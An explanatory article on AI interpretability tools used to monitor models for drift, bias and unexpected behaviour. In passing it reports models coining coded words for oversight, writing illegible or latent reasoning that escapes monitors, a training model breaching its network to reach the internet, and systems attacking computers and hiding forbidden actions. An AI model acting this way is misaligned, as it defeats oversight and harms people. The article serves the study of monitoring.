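# Reading the internal languages of AI models to monitor drift, bias and unexpected behaviour

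## What a model's internal language is and what a monitor looks for

A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text, but everything it does in between is done with numbers. Those numbers represent what the model has worked out about the conversation, such as who the user seems to be, how a line of verse will rhyme, or perhaps that the exchange looks like a test. Much of this never appears in the answer. Researchers have built tools that turn the numbers into words or measurements, and companies have begun to connect these tools to alarms that alert people when a model starts to behave differently, unfairly or unexpectedly. This practice draws on the older fields of interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a neural network represent, and statistical process monitoring, which was developed in factories to tell real changes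 in a stream of measurements from ordinary fluctuation.

### From text to activations

A transformer, the design behind most modern language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It replaces each token in the input with its row, so the layers that follow work only with numbers.

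The rows then pass through a stack of layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a lay explanation of the subject, puts the stack at probably around 100 layers in the strongest models and the length of each list at thousands of numbers. A layer does two jobs. It brings in information from earlier tokens (researchers call this step attention), and it then does further computing on each token's list separately. It does not overwrite the list, though. It adds its result to what was there:

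list after the layer = list before the layer + what the layer computed

This running total is the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer while the model processes one token. The interpretability paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as a memory shared by all the layers and traces how its contents change from layer to layer. In the earliest layers, an activation encodes little more than which token came in. The word "bank" starts with the same numbers in "river bank" and "savings bank", but a few layers later the numbers differ because attention has added information from the neighbouring word. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and draws its next token from those scores.

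A person can't simply read these lists, partly because there are too many numbers. A conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model of 100 layers produces 100,000 activations of 5,000 numbers each, or half a billion numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that even a single activation is opaque. No engineer decided what the 812th number in the list should mean. Training set all the numbers together, and a concept typically spreads over many positions, while each position helps represent many concepts.

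### Directions

Meaning seems to lie in a pattern across an activation's whole list of numbers. A direction is a line in activation space along which one concept or trait grows stronger or weaker, and the dot product measures how far an activation extends along it.

Suppose a toy model has activations of only three numbers, and suppose researchers have found that the concept "Russian" lies along the direction d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). At one token the model's activation is a = (2, −1, 3). To take the dot product, multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results:

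a · d = (2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0) + (3 × 0.8) = 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6

At another token the activation is b = (2, 4, −1):

b · d = (2 × 0.6) + (4 × 0) + (−1 × 0.8) = 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.4

The concept is strong in a and nearly absent in b, even though the first number is 2 in both. The second number changes the most, but it is unrelated to the concept.

For real models, the Global Workspace paper computes one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Each direction measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce that token, now or later in the text. There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so the directions overlap, and an activation can be broken down into concepts in more than one way. For example, if (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) each stand for a concept, the activation (1, 1) could be the first two concepts together or the third alone. The paper finds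 that only a small number of directions are strongly active at any one time, so it looks for descriptions that use few of them. Even so, readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

The word "language" is partly literal here, since activations seem to have something like a grammar. The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста* reports on a study by researchers at Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft Research, who guessed that models store each word together with its role in the sentence. They wrote a formula that does the same, encoded phrases with it, and swapped the result in for the real activations. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, still solved its tasks almost as well, with the largest gap, 2.36%, in arithmetic. The researchers also moved "clever" from the poet's slot to the spy's in "The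 spy helped the clever poet", and the model then treated the spy as the clever one. Such edits worked about 90% of the time. The formula is only an approximate fit, because a separate model that recovered sentences from activations did better on the formula's tidied versions than on the real activations, in one case 96% against 71%.

### Activations, neuralese and drifted words

People use "internal language" to mean three things that are easy to confuse. The most basic is activations, which every transformer has, even if it writes in plain English.

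Neuralese is information that a model passes to itself, or to another model, as numbers instead of words. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares written reasoning to a scratchpad. One pass through the layers can take a problem only so far, so the model writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. These notes make up its chain of thought, which people can read, but each step reduces the final activation to a single token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning in chess, describes a method named Coconut that skips this reduction and feeds the final activation straight back in, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. Ten such steps replace ten written tokens and leave no text to read. Part of the appeal is that an activation can hold far more information than a token. One token from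 a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 64,000.

Looping can also happen before a model outputs any token. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) separates "width-based" methods such as Coconut, which add extra steps that consist of numbers, from "depth-based" methods, which send activations through the same layers repeatedly. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times does eight layers' worth of processing. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune in September that OpenAI had used this technique, also known as recurrent depth, in part of its Astra model. OpenAI replied that Astra is not a neuralese model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The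 difference between neuralese models and ordinary transformers is a matter of degree, because ordinary transformers also pass numbers from layer to layer. For a monitor, the important measure is how much computation a model can do before it has to output a token.

The text a model writes can also drift away from ordinary usage. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during part of the reasoning model o3's training, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to oversight and grading outside the task's own story. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot this. The same article reports that GPT-5 used "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, for nearly anything connected with evaluation. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsense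 phrases and random words into their reasoning and then answered in coherent prose. Such gibberish is easy to notice, but a familiar word with a new meaning is harder for a monitor to catch, since a filter that searches for "evaluation" will pass a sentence about watchers.

### Drift, bias and unexpected behaviour

Input drift is a change over time in what users or tools send to the model. A tax-advice chatbot gets different questions in April than in August, so its answers change even though the model has not. Model drift is a change in how the model responds to the same inputs, usually after an update.

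OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case of model drift. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company traced the increase to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward favoured metaphors with creatures in them, and references to creatures spread to answers outside that personality.

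Input drift can look just like this in the output alone. When OpenAI investigated again, around the release of GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the Nerdy share of responses had doubled, total goblin mentions would have risen by about two thirds without any change to the model. Separating the two kinds of drift requires holding the inputs fixed. OpenAI did something close to this when it tracked goblin rates during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose in nearly the same proportion, which a shift in users' choices could not have caused.

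Bias can mean two different faults. One is unequal treatment of groups, as when a bank's model turns down applicants from one group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. The other is systematic error, a mistake that consistently leans the same way, whoever it affects. The Nerdy reward was biased only in the second sense. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Internal readings are relevant to unequal treatment because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, activations can represent a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals it, even if the user never mentions it.

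Unexpected behaviour is anything a system does that its developers or users did not plan for. One instance may be enough to identify it, without a trend or a comparison between groups. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined its activations and found that they persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The categories overlap, and the goblins, for example, were also unexpected.

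### The parts of a monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts any measurement of a working system as monitoring. But a monitor that raises alarms needs a signal to read, a score that reduces each interaction or batch to one number, a reference period that shows how the score normally behaves, an alarm rule, and a response.

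A monitor for goblin mentions could read ChatGPT's answers and use the daily number of mentions per million answers as its score. If the score averages 40 over a four-week reference period and rarely strays more than 10 from that, the alarm rule might be to alert an engineer whenever it passes 60. A 175% rise from the average would take the score to 110 and set off the alarm, and the engineer would then send the old and new models the same prompts and compare their answers. To monitor an internal trait, one would replace the word count with the average dot product between the model's activations and a direction, and keep the rest of the monitor the same.

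Practitioners at NIST's workshops had trouble with nearly all of these parts. They asked whether anyone had established baselines, called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and complained that it was unclear what to do after a monitor detects an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also note that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist.

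The response may have several stages. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI starts with probes, small classifiers that each detect one property of an activation. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to call in a human. In September 2026 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

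None of these tools determines what counts as acceptable. In *Monitoring AI systems*, Onnes (2022) defines a monitor as something that identifies output that does not meet expectations, which she calls prescriptions and which must come from people outside the monitor. If the monitor instead learned them from data on normal behaviour, as fraud detection does with credit card use, it would be a second model of the process the AI system already models, and so would not provide an independent standard. Flagging improbable outputs would not work either, because the more possible outputs there are, the less probable each one becomes. Her examples are a lending system whose training data do not determine what a fair decision would be, and a treatment recommender that learned from several hospitals and must now follow the protocols of one.

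A reference period can't replace a standard for how the model should behave. If a lending model already treated one group worse during the reference period, a monitor that looks only for change won't flag that treatment if it continues unchanged.

People who agree on all this still disagree about what a monitor should read. Some want to translate internal states into words with a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe an activation in text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such descriptions can be wrong and are too expensive for large-scale monitoring. Others would use probes to measure a few chosen traits inside the model. More sceptical people would monitor only the system's visible behaviour. Many safety researchers would rather keep the model's reasoning in readable text, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*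 that this opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models scale. These groups disagree on five questions: whether the translations are true, whether internal readings reveal what behaviour hides, whether the readings keep their meaning when the model or its users change, when a reading shows bias, and whether anyone can watch many signals at once without too many false alarms.

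## The case for translating internal states into words

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and researchers at Anthropic had little idea what to look for inside the model. They could have trained a probe for almost any property, but a probe detects only the property its makers chose in advance. People who favour translation therefore want a tool that describes whatever an activation contains, so that an auditor who starts without a theory can form one by reading the descriptions.

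Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that unprompted descriptions are better evidence than answers to an auditor's questions. If an auditor asks a decoder whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer, and a decoder that is only guessing may well output "yes". If "Russian" appears in an unprompted description, it could still be a mistake, but the auditor didn't suggest it. Other language models can also search, group and summarise thousands of descriptions written in ordinary language, which aren't limited to a fixed list of labels.

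The recent case rests mostly on two tools Anthropic published in 2026. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in short passages, and the Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training a verbaliser is difficult because nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so nobody can grade one directly. A natural language autoencoder tests descriptions indirectly, using a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried a good deal of information about it.

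According to Anthropic, the method needs three copies of one language model. The target is the model under study, and its weights stay frozen. The verbaliser turns one of the target's activations into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation.

A round trip begins when the target processes some text and the researchers copy its activation h at one token and one layer. For three Claude models, they chose a layer two-thirds of the way through. They rescale h to length 1, because only its direction matters here. They then give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a concept, with a placeholder token in place of the concept. They replace the placeholder's row from the vocabulary table with h, multiplied by a constant, so the verbaliser reads the activation as if it were a word. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages.

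The reconstructor receives those passages and never sees h. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It processes the description, takes its own activation at the last token and applies a learned linear adjustment. The result is its estimate of h. Training tries to make the error of this estimate small, on average, over many activations:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

z is the description, AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, E is an average, and the double bars denote the length of the difference between the lists h and AR(z). If h = (0.6, 0.8) and the estimate is (0.8, 0.6), the differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

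Whether 0.08 is good depends on how much activations differ from each other in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄, without using the description. If that error is 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A score of 0 means the descriptions were useless to the reconstructor, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

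Fresh copies of the target can't do this. A verbaliser that has never received a deep-layer activation in place of a word writes nonsense, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically brings the FVE to around 0.3–0.4.

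The summaries are a weak point in the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Opus to name the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, and they write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". Opus had the text but not the activation, so the verbaliser is first trained on one model's guesses about what another model represents. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary documents rather than chats. They reasoned that Opus would have less to guess about when the text had no assistant character.

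The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In the recipe for open models, the verbaliser writes a group of candidate descriptions for each activation. Each description's reward is the negative of the reconstructor's squared error, so closer reconstructions give higher rewards. The reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser's language from moving too far from where it started. FVE rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the training steps, reaching 0.6–0.8 in the finished autoencoders.

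The readable English this yields is a little surprising, since the reward is only for reconstruction. The two models could have developed a private code, with odd strings of tokens standing for numbers. Something like this happened in early runs without the warm start, when some descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. With the warm start, the text has stayed readable, and tests for hidden codes have found little. The verbaliser could also have copied out the source text. It sometimes quotes a sentence, but it can't copy everything because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

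Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev independently built a closely related one while Anthropic was preparing its paper.

### The planned rhyme

In the simplest demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line usually ends in "starving rabbit". Earlier work on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, found that the model represents "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before it starts writing the second.

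Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the activation at the line break after "grab it" and ran the verbaliser on it. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also contained confabulations (fluent but false claims), such as a quotation about a white jacket that does not appear in the prompt. The researchers say they read these texts for recurring themes and don't rely on single details.

A recurring theme could still be the verbaliser's own guess, because a line about a carrot makes a rabbit fairly likely anyway. To test whether the description had picked up something the model uses, the researchers edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and left the rest alone. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

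Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

This difference is a direction that leads from the rabbit plan to the mouse plan. They then added it to the model's real activation at the line break, an operation known as steering:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the push. At α = 0.5, the added list has half the magnitude of the activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. One new line ended in "a ferocious mouse".

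The effect is real, but steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. When the researchers replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the plan, so the researchers may have used the wrong layer for Opus.

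The edited description was full of the word "mouse", so another possible explanation is that the direction simply makes that word more likely everywhere, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment addresses this. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewards even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, built a direction in the same way and added it at a single token of the system prompt. This made odd answers much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random direction of the same kind. The edit didn't involve the word "odd" or any number, so the change must have worked through the model's representation of the reward. However, the original behaviour depends on the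 size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### The replies in Russian

Researchers already knew the answer in the rhyme test. The language switching was a real fault, which they investigated before Opus 4.6 was ready for release. The stray replies came in Russian, Spanish, Arabic and other languages.

One of the prompts that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but that word does not seem to have triggered the reply. "Russian" appeared in the descriptions of tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model had inferred from cues a reader would hardly notice that the user's first language was "really" Russian.

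The researchers next looked at five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They counted how often the descriptions named each language along each transcript. In every case, the descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it, and almost never named other foreign languages. A verbaliser that was merely prone to mention foreign languages would have spread its mentions across several of them.

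The guess was so early and so firm that the researchers thought it unlikely to have come from the prompt, and they suspected the training data. If the data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, a model could best predict those answers by detecting each prompt's original language from small traces that survive translation. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

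The outcome is clearer than the tool's contribution to it. The faulty data would confirm the diagnosis even if half the descriptions had been wrong. An engineer without a verbaliser could also have seen the Russian answers and gone straight to searching for English prompts paired with Russian answers. The descriptions added that the model's internal states encoded an assumption about the user, which makes mistranslated data a much more likely cause than, say, a fault in how the model picks its next token. Nobody repeated the investigation without the tool, so the time it saved is unknown.

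### The Jacobian lens

A verbaliser is a large language model, so it may draw conclusions that go beyond the activation it receives. The Jacobian lens is much less able to do this because at each layer it only multiplies the activation by a matrix, a fixed table of numbers. Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

It improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which takes the fixed matrix that turns a model's last activation into token scores and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. The top-scoring tokens serve as a rough description of that activation. This works well near the end of the model but produces gibberish in layers further back, because they encode "spider" differently from the last layer.

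To correct for this, one has to know what the remaining layers usually do to an activation. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output number moves when someone nudges each input number slightly. The Global Workspace paper computes the Jacobian from an activation at layer ℓ to the activations at the last layer, and averages it:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. It includes later positions because a model may store a concept now and use the word several sentences later. It covers many prompts because a single Jacobian would mix the concept with its use in that prompt, where the model may be using "spider" to produce "eight". Over 1,000 prompts, the particular uses largely cancel out and the general tendency to say "spider" remains.

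Reading an activation then takes one extra multiplication:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

W is the model's final matrix, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before W, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the list of words. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, turns the formula into the logit lens.

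A toy model with two numbers per activation makes the difference visible. Let the final matrix score "spider" by the first number and "ant" by the second, and let an activation halfway through be (1, 3). The logit lens reads these numbers as they stand and puts "ant" first, by 3 to 1. Now suppose that the remaining layers usually double the second number and move it into first place, and move the first number into second place. The average Jacobian has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), so

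J h = (0 × 1 + 2 × 3, 1 × 1 + 0 × 3) = (6, 1)

and the Jacobian lens puts "spider" first.

The resulting lists contain words that appear neither in the prompt nor in the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five, it wrote the numbers, while the lists included "halfway" and "done". When it had to copy out a sentence about an old painting while thinking about citrus fruits, "orange" came top at several layers. In the clearest example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing out any working. The result of each step came top in the order a person would calculate them. On a scale where the whole model is 100 layers deep, these were 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

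The lens has one direction for each token, so it can't name a concept that needs two or more tokens. It also picks up noise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October describe the J++ lens, an attempt to reduce that noise. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, still producing only one matrix per layer. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although the company presents this as an informal result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

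### Swapping one concept for another

Finding "spider" in a list doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. The word might be a by-product that has no effect on the answer. The Global Workspace paper therefore includes many experiments in which the researchers swapped one concept for another and observed the effect on the answer.

For a swap they take the directions of two tokens and measure how much of each the activation contains. They exchange the two amounts and leave everything else as it was:

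c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two directions. Its pseudoinverse, V⁺, computes the amount of each correctly even if the directions overlap, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, though neither "spider" nor "eight" appears in the text. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, picking substitutes at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the substitute in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

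The model seems to work out the animal first and then look up its number of legs. Swapping the two animals took effect earlier than swapping the two numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" contained a little of "8", and the animal swap worked only by inserting the new answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. With "China" in place of "France", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed mostly where the lens had barely detected the original concept, so a weak reading is a warning that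 the lens may be missing what the model uses.

The paper uses "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions, usually 25 at most, can reproduce when added together in positive amounts. This part accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. To test whether it matters more than the rest, the researchers used another method to build directions for the intermediate concepts, taking average differences between activations, and split each direction into a J-space component and a far larger remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space values fixed, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept back in.

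This result raises a concern for natural language autoencoders, because their training rewards them for explaining variance, and here a small share of the variance carries most of the reasoning. A description with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 leaves out 30% of the variance, which is more than the entire J-space accounts for. A verbaliser could therefore describe most of an activation correctly and still miss the part an auditor cares about.

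The researchers also tried to suppress the J-space altogether. At each token, they removed the ten strongest word directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging whether a review was positive, or picking the odd one out. Accuracy on school maths problems fell a good deal when the model had to answer at once, but much less when it could write out its working. The written steps evidently replaced some of what the model would otherwise have held internally, so the lens may find more when a model writes less.

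Some processing doesn't go through the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", it named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was near the top of the word lists in all three tasks, but the model didn't use it to continue the text. According to the paper, a sufficiently practised bad habit might bypass the J-space in the same way, and the lens would then give no useful sign of it.

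Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to review the paper publicly. The reviewer took it as strong evidence that models have a working memory for intermediate results, and regarded the lens as a crude but useful way to access it. The reviewer also looked for simpler explanations of how the model answers two-step questions. One possibility is that the model adds a general direction for "Frenchness" to one for "capital city" and gets Paris without using France as an intermediate step. If so, swapping countries and swapping capitals should work about equally well in the middle layers, but in the paper's results swapping countries works better there. However, the reviewer's own team found some prompts where the two were comparable on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

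The reviewer found the experiments with more abstract concepts more persuasive. In one, the model was given a history of choices between A and B and told that the latest had made it happy or sad. At the final full stop, before the model had produced a letter, the top words in its internal state were about repeating the choice or switching. Swapping these contents between the happy and sad prompts reversed the letter both times. The reviewer sees little reason for "switch" to appear at a full stop unless the model were going to use it.

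According to the review, the lens is likely to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. The review recommends the tool for suggesting hypotheses and expresses less confidence in using it to confirm them. The team's work on Qwen also shows how much the vocabulary limits what the lens can read. Qwen has many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. After an ambiguous line of verse, the lens listed tokens meaning "what does this mean", followed by "song" or "poem". When the team steered against those tokens, the model got worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. These results are preliminary, but if they hold, an English-language model might well represent the same question, and the lens would have no single word for it.

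### Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

Before either of these tools, the main hope for reading a model without a prior question was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. As *i am the golden gate bridge* explains, its training loss combines an error for poor reconstruction with a penalty that adds up the strength of every active feature times the length of its direction. The penalty keeps the number of active features small. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted features that people could interpret. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but 65% of them were dead, meaning that they never activated in 10 million tokens. The features also come without names, so a person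 or another model has to study the texts that activate each one and choose a label. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how the early excitement faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Researchers still use the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describe a new variant that averages over a whole turn of conversation. Sparse autoencoders exist because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but that premise is now disputed. *I Can See Everything* discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that it was largely a misreading, and that in one modern model about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function. The essay describes the work as important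 and some of the excitement about it as overblown.

Activation oracles are verbalisers that answer an auditor's questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in or whether the model suspects a test. Training one requires activations for which researchers already know the answer, usually because an instruction in the prompt revealed it. This limits training to cases where the answer is easy to obtain, even though the oracle will also be used on harder ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built several oracles and found that rewording a question could move the scores by 10 percentage points either way. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated reason involving a memorable brand name. They found such errors harder to spot than those of an ordinary verbaliser, because the oracle can build a plausible answer around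 the question. An auditor with a specific question may still prefer to ask it rather than read through descriptions hoping the subject comes up. Starting from a trained verbaliser improved the oracles, although a less compute-intensive method, in which a model first learns to reproduce the words just before an activation, was often about as good.

### What Anthropic now wants from these tools

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team historically wanted to understand neural networks completely, by taking them apart and describing how the pieces work together. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that a team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

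Anthropic's team now concentrates on two practical jobs, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One is to monitor models for misalignment they don't put into words. Lindsey expects reading a model's answers and chain of thought to catch less misalignment as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

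The other job is to trace unwanted behaviour to its cause. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone then has to explain publicly why it happened. According to Lindsey, the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time or what in its surroundings influenced the decision.

Translation suits investigation better than monitoring. An investigator reads a limited number of descriptions and can check each lead against other evidence, as the researchers did with the mistranslated training data. A monitor has to run unattended, so it needs a score rather than a paragraph of text. One way to produce a score, suggested by the count of language names in the Russian case, is to choose a word and track how often it occurs in the descriptions over time. But whoever chooses the word has already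 decided what to look for, and at that point it may be simpler to measure the trait directly.

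## The case for measuring a few chosen traits inside the model

A monitoring score should take little enough compute to run on every conversation, and it should always be the same for the same activation. A verbaliser meets both requirements poorly, because it generates several passages per activation and may word them differently on another run. A dot product with a fixed direction takes one multiplication for each number in the activation and always gives the same result.

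Like the Jacobian lens, a dot product leaves little room for fabrication. A sycophancy score can be too high or too low, but it can't contain a made-up quotation. The score can still be misleading, because the direction may track something that often accompanies sycophancy, such as long, warm answers. An engineer can check for this fairly easily by collecting long, warm answers that aren't sycophantic and seeing whether the score stays low.

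### A linear probe, from labels to threshold

Suppose a company wants to flag requests for help with a cyberattack. Experts label a few hundred prompts, 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless request. Engineers run each prompt through the model and save an activation, often the one at the last token in a middle layer. A linear probe has one weight for each number in that activation, plus a constant b:

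p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p serves as an estimated probability that the prompt is an attack. With w = (1, −2) and b = −1, the activation (4, 0.5) gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and p = 0.88, while (1, 1) gives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 and p = 0.12.

Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to reduce the average of

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

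where y is the label. An attack that scores 0.88 adds a loss of 0.13, and an attack that scores 0.12 adds 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The engineers then test the probe on prompts it hasn't seen. They usually summarise the results with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and four harmless prompts score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 12 pairs. The attack scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

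Probes this simple can rank well. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained them on two small open models with at most 1,000 examples per task. The median AUC was 0.99 for telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, 0.95 for harmful prompts in general, and 0.85 for personal information. (These figures are for the original models; fine-tuning often lowered them.)

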